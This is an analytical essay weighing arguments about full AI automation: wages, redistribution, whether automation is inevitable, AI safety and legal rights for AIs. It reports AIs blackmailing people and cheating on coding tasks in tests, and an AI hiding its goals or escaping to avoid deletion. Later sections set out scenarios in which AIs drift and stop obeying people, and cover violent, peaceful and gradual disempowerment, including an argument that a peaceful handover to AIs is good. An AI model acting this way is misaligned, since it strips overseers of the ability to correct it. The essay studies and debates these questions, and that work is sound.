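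For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who produced little, and they could quickly raise the value of that labor by importing machines and know-how. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this catch-up, because cheap labor would no longer attract investment. Each country's income relative to the others would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

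Poor countries could still grow richer in absolute terms as their own capital multiplied. But a government can redistribute only what it can tax, and most of the companies that own the AIs would be abroad. Natural resources would help a few countries, but even if the poorest countries owned all of the world's natural resources, they probably wouldn't receive more than 5 percent of world income for a long time. Foreigners own much of what those countries have, including about half of South Africa's natural resources. A laid-off garment worker in Bangladesh would need help from American or Chinese taxpayers, but the rise in social spending that the founders cite took place within countries, where the recipients could vote.

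### Governments that no longer need their people

Rich democracies might have the money and still decline to share it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with the founders that how a society produces its goods largely determines how its people live, and is worried for that reason. If a government doesn't need its citizens' work, they can live well only if their rulers are kind or if people who produce nothing somehow keep their power, and Keller thinks it unwise to rely on either.

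*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how the neglect would come about. A modern state depends on taxes on what its people and companies produce. Schools, roads, fair courts and safety nets make people more productive, so the state gets back part of what it spends on them. People can also make demands of the state because it needs the revenue they bring in. Once AI does the work, that revenue comes from the companies that own the AI, and educating people no longer adds to it.

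The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the new curse to be stronger because AI, unlike oil, would not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers that even an oil state needs.

Rulers' need for soldiers may do more to protect ordinary people than their need for workers. A commenter in an online debate about the founders' views pointed out that rulers have always needed the labor of the masses, yet treated them terribly for most of history. In this account, ordinary people's lives improved because firearms made mass armies worth having, and rulers needed people to fight in them. Autonomous weapons would end that need. Another participant doubted the history, since modern armies are fairly small and could already crush most uprisings,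 yet economic power and culture restrain them. The dispute makes little difference to the founders' case, because soldiering is paid work and full automation would remove the need for both workers and troops.

In oil states, how much of the wealth reaches ordinary people can depend heavily on the ruler. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109, and the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that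 fear.

Norway is the encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person, and it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not. This helps the founders' case, because they offer assurance only about rich democracies. But unlike people in a fully automated economy, Norwegians still work, and oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue.

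All these comparisons are loose. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments coming to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil. This has not yet happened in the United States, where corporate taxes make up only 7 percent of federal revenue.

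The founders reply that the rich have less political power than people think. They write that research consistently finds that campaign spending has only small effects on voters, and that wealthy donors can't reliably sway elections or legislation. They also argue that the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes and large welfare programs if they could.

This is decent evidence about today's democracies. The studies measure the effect of an additional dollar of campaign spending when candidates still have to win votes from people whose work the economy needs. They don't cover a country in which a few owners pay nearly all the taxes, can move their capital abroad within a year, and own the machines that do the policing. The survival of the welfare state also can't show whether people's votes or the need for their labor held back the rich.

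Pensioners are a partial test of whether votes alone can secure people a share of the wealth, because most of them neither work nor fight but all of them can vote. Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, took 37 percent of federal spending in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which suggests that votes matter a lot. However, most pensioners paid into the system for decades, and the workers who pay for it now expect to benefit in turn. Voters can also still respond to AI. Reuters reported that the November 2026 midterm elections depended partly on a backlash against its rapid expansion.

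Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, since high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also think democracy could survive, because people whose work is no longer needed may still be able to cause enough damage that rulers must listen to them. Redistribution would then depend on the threat of damage, and that threat would fail if surveillance became as good as Drago and Laine expect. No democracy has governed a population whose work nobody needed, so the founders' evidence is much stronger for the first years of full automation than for the decades after it.

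Barnett was more guarded in the January 2025 article on wages, writing that people might eventually lose their wealth "through expropriation or through violent revolution." If that happened, Barnett wrote, AGI might be bad for human welfare, because people could not go back to living on wages. Barnett thought welfare and charity were especially promising if AI alignment, the effort to make AIs act as people intend, ensured continued support for human well-being. Nine months later, the founders mentioned neither expropriation nor alignment in their joint essay. Their case for a "quite small" risk relies on the growth of welfare spending and the weakness of donors, and neither would protect people from a government or an AI that took what they owned.

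## Whether full automation is inevitable and should be hastened

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nobody can prevent full automation, and that people should hasten it because they have so much to gain from it. Someone who doubts that governments would share the wealth in time has a reason to want automation to come slowly.

Mechanize's founders compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that human choice does not affect which technologies arise or their rough order.

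### The argument from history

Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope until people learned to grind lenses. The founders think that once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army, much as Spain did.

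The cases of Hall and Bell show that individual inventors are replaceable. They are weaker evidence that societies have no choice, because both inventors of the aluminum process lived in countries that allowed them to use it.

The founders also look at past attempts to stop technologies. They set aside nuclear power, which countries can restrict without losing much because coal and gas also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs censored printers but failed to stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The founders don't consider human cloning an exception, because they think it would take decades to give anyone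 an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot give it up permanently.

They put full automation in that class, and they expect it to outcompete AI tools that only assist workers. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

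"Inevitable" here means that full automation will come eventually, that nobody can change when it comes, and that how it comes about makes little difference to the outcome. The evidence is much stronger for some of these three claims than for others.

### Whether it will come eventually

The founders list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations all reached. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, uses the same example against them. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs rather than in carts. A society can evidently have a useful technology within reach and not use it.

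But the Aztecs had no neighbors with carts until the Spanish arrived and conquered them. A country that declined to automate today would have to hold out against rivals that did automate.

Silk is a better case of deliberate control. China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, apparently on pain of death, although anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune. The Byzantine Empire then guarded it for several centuries more. But both kept making silk themselves, and a government that kept AI from others in the same way would still automate its own economy.

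No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and countries keep far fewer warheads than at the Cold War peak. This is evidence that rivals can restrain themselves. But they would give up much more by not using AI workers, because a nuclear weapon deters enemies without being detonated, while an AI worker earns money only when it runs.

Drago objects that no evidence could count against the founders' theory. If people give up a technology, the founders can say that its advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. The objection goes a little too far, since anyone could have predicted that cloning a genius would bring no advantage for the twenty years the clone needed to grow up. But the theory has had few tests, because hardly any technology has offered an advantage as fast and as large as full automation would.

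Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, criticized the essay on different grounds. He grants that humanity coordinates badly now, but thinks it could get better at acting on shared intentions, and that a civilization able to do so could choose its technologies. Another participant replied that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while AI poses a problem for the next 10 to 50. This is a serious difficulty for Kulveit's argument, unless people can first coordinate on something smaller that gives them time for the larger change.

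Drago hopes a rival technology will win in the market. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still uncompetitive, and with scale it became cheap enough to challenge coal. Drago wants the same for AI that assists people, including personal AIs that each work for one user. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, builds these personal AIs, so both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. One weakness in the comparison is that a solar panel makes the same electricity as a coal plant without the coal, while an assistant competing with a robot still needs a person. Once the robot can do everything the person does, the person only adds cost. Drago concedes that assistants may not stay competitive at every task forever. Personal AIs make more sense as a plan for who owns the machines than as a way to keep people at work.

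The founders are probably right, then, that full automation will come eventually if it is technically possible and countries keep competing. Whether it should come in 2040 or 2140 is a separate question.

### Whether anyone can change the timing

The founders don't really disagree with their critics here. They accept that delay may be possible, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable," which makes sense only if the date can change.

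Drago argues that people's choices have already changed how soon full automation will arrive. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors backed OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there doubted it would succeed. Talent is so scarce that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after being refused, reportedly added half a billion more. If so few people can advance the field, where they choose to work affects how fast it moves.

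Barnett and colleagues, however, estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, soon after the hardware made it possible. But people also decide how much to invest in hardware.

The founders say the only real choice is to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. If so, they bear less responsibility for any harm and deserve correspondingly less credit for the benefits, since a rival would soon have done the same work. For example, if Mechanize brings full automation forward by a month, it can claim credit for only a month's worth of the benefits.

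### Whether the outcome depends on how it comes

The founders' historical examples are about which inventions appear, and they are much weaker evidence of what happens to people afterward. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, and the invention changed Europe far more. Spain conquered the Aztec Empire even though the two had similar institutions in 1519.

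One critic of the essay compared automation to stopping a car, which a driver can do by braking or by hitting a wall. Others argued that even a delay of one generation might let people learn how to build advanced AI safely. Drago added that the order of inventions matters, because people can build defenses against cyberattacks before they build better ways to attack.

The founders answer that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces AIs with strange goals that nobody intended, just as evolution produced humans who love ice cream. In their view, once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals, so engineers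 have only one try to make them safe.

The founders think the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so it is more like a child's upbringing, which predicts a good deal about what people come to value. The founders also reject the book's evidence of alien motives, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler, because humans do all of those things.

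That last reply is less comforting than the founders suppose. A very powerful AI with human motives could be dangerous too, since humans have often killed for power.

Their stronger argument is that engineers will get many tries, because there are many stages between a harmless AI and one that could take over the world. The founders place Microsoft somewhere in the middle of that range, since it is hard to shut down but unable to conquer anyone. At each stage engineers can find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

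This works only for faults that people can detect. In a 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to supervise a smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling untrustworthy AIs, replied that in one experiment such chains of models had helped with chess puzzles but not with training the model that grades ChatGPT's answers.

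Fixing problems in AIs also takes time. The faster new generations of AI arrive, the less engineers learn from each one. A complete pause would not solve this, because engineers learn partly by watching AIs in use. The founders' account of safety is therefore a decent argument against stopping, but not for going faster.

### What faster medicine is worth

The founders' best reason for speed is medical. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that longer lives depend more on a much larger economy than on better medical research. No research budget could have produced an MRI scanner in 1925. The machine needs liquid helium to cool its magnets, sensitive radio electronics, and computers fast enough to turn the signals into images, all of which other industries had to develop. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it reached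 millions of patients only after wartime engineers learned to grow microbes in bulk. The founders expect that repairing cells one molecule at a time will require industries that don't exist yet, and they want AIs to build and staff them.

This explains why a company that cares about medicine might automate programming first. But the AIs must improve software and then expand industry before they can supply the new treatments, so a faster coding agent today may do little for someone who is already eighty.

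Barnett told Kulveit that faster AI could save billions of lives. In a later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett again bases the case for faster AI on the medicine, prosperity and new products that people alive today would enjoy, rather than on effects over billions of years.

AI medicine might save billions of lives in total, but a delay would lose only the people who die while waiting. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population. Even on the very generous assumption that full automation would end all deaths the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lose 60 million lives. That delay would still be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller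 reduction in that risk.

The dispute therefore depends on how much a year's delay would improve safety. Barnett doubts that a pause would meaningfully reduce the risk of a violent takeover, and considers the risk low enough to accept even if it would. In the 2024 post, however, Barnett would probably not have accepted a 40-point rise in the chance of extinction in exchange for curing aging. The gap between 0.7 and 40 points is wide, and Barnett does not estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk.

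### Violent and peaceful disempowerment

Kulveit called the essay on inevitability an example of clever people justifying something evil, and cited a 2023 comment by Barnett as evidence that he had changed his mind. In it, Barnett described a scenario in which robots and AI go from producing 10 percent of the world's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hand real power to the AIs, keeping only their titles. The AIs are willing to serve at first, but their values drift, and eventually they stop listening to people. Humanity ends up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely and "very bad," and hoped that people could use AI to foresee and prevent it.

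Barnett replied that the scenario was still the best guess at how things could go wrong, but that the comment had used "disempowerment" too loosely. In violent disempowerment, AIs seize power by force, which Barnett considers wrong but unlikely. In peaceful disempowerment, people willingly transfer power through law and trade, which Barnett considers probably good or at least neutral. Barnett pointed to another 2023 comment that had already described a peaceful AI takeover as good, and said that some views had changed, though less than Kulveit inferred.

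The older comment is evidence that Barnett has been consistent, but the distinction doesn't remove the danger in the 2023 scenario. That scenario is a peaceful handover until its last step. Nobody deceives anyone, and the AIs are almost perfectly aligned when people give up power. Barnett counts a handover as peaceful only if the AIs don't later turn on people or take all their wealth. Nobody can know at the time of the handover whether they will, and if they do, people will already have given up the means to resist.

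Barnett also has moral reasons for accepting the handover. Barnett leans toward preference utilitarianism, the view that satisfying preferences is what matters morally. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett argues that a sophisticated AI's preferences count even though it is made of silicon rather than flesh. We let children grow up and shape the future even when their values differ from ours. Most people would be horrified if parents ordered a genetically engineered child who had to serve them and whose brain they could rewrite for disobedience, and Barnett thinks standard plans for aligning AI are uncomfortably similar.

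Guillaume Corlouer objected that an AI might plan and pursue goals without experiencing anything, in which case its preferences might not matter in themselves. Barnett thinks such an AI is unlikely, because consciousness is widespread among animals and probably does something useful for them. Nobody has a tested theory of consciousness that would settle the disagreement. If Corlouer's worry is right, a peaceful handover could leave the future in the control of AIs that nothing can benefit or harm.

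### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and five co-authors set out the main rival view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), some months before the exchange. They agree with Barnett that AIs could take over without a coup, but think this could be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and co-authors share Drago and Laine's worry that a state will neglect citizens it no longer needs. They extend the argument to the economy, where companies could increasingly produce for other companies and their AIs, and to culture, where AIs could write what people read and become their companions.

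Each change makes the others harder to correct. Voters might ask the government to restrain AI companies, but the companies can use their wealth to influence the government, and AI-made media can influence the voters. Competition keeps the process going even when everyone sees where it leads, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind. People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

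The argument is theoretical, and nobody has observed the full process. Its account of competition resembles the founders' own reason for thinking automation is inevitable. If competition forces firms to replace their cleaners with machines, it may also force them to replace the directors who are supposed to represent human owners.

Barnett answers that people can lose influence and still live better. European landowners lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, yet many stayed rich because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he also compared future humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who are too few and too weak to be worth attacking.

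Hunter-gatherers are an unfortunate example, because most such peoples lost their land to farmers and governments that wanted it for other uses. Barnett sees the danger and replies that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and trade, and that AIs may protect weaker minds because newer AIs will one day surpass them too. But hunter-gatherers could also negotiate and trade, and this often didn't save their land.

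### If AIs keep what they earn

Barnett proposes to keep the peace by giving capable AIs legal rights, gradually and with limits. An AI that its owner can delete at any time has a reason to hide its goals or escape. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it is allowed to own property and sign contracts, it can earn money and buy paperclips, and crime would put that at risk. A critic replied that an AI with no conscience would keep looking for crimes it could get away with, whatever rights it had. Barnett answered that good laws make such crimes unprofitable for most agents, as they do for most people.

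The proposal is Barnett's own, and it is hard to reconcile with the founders' joint argument that automation would make people wealthy. If AIs had a right to their own earnings, they would no longer be the unpaid workforce in the comparison with Qatar.

In the worked example from the section on wages, output rises from 100 to 6,310 when labor and capital both grow 100-fold. If people own the AIs, people receive all of it. If the AIs own themselves and keep their wages, the AIs receive 3,748 and people receive 2,562, almost all of it from capital and land. That is still more than 25 times what people had before, so rights for AIs would not make humanity poor at first. But the AIs could save their wages and buy capital and land, and the human share would then keep shrinking.

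Lukas Finnveden, commenting on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, doubted that AIs would have anything to save, because competition among cheap copies would push their pay down to their running costs, as in Barnett's own model of wages. The money would then go to the owners of chips and power plants, who would at first be people, so the founders' promise of wealth would still hold. But an AI that earns only its running costs has little to spend on its own goals, so it has much less to lose by breaking the law.

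Barnett replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages, and that they might earn more for a while, or indefinitely if regulation limited their number. But if AIs earn little, rights do less to keep the peace, and if they earn a lot, they gradually come to own the economy.

Barnett also suggests that well-aligned AIs could donate their income to people, so humanity would lose little by granting them rights. People would then depend on the AIs' generosity, or on the training that made them generous. One commenter noted that Anthropic could ask its model Claude to sign its rights back to the company, and Claude would agree. The commenter also pointed out that AI companies would invest less if they could not keep what their models earned. Legal rights for AIs might therefore delay the automation that Mechanize was founded to hasten.
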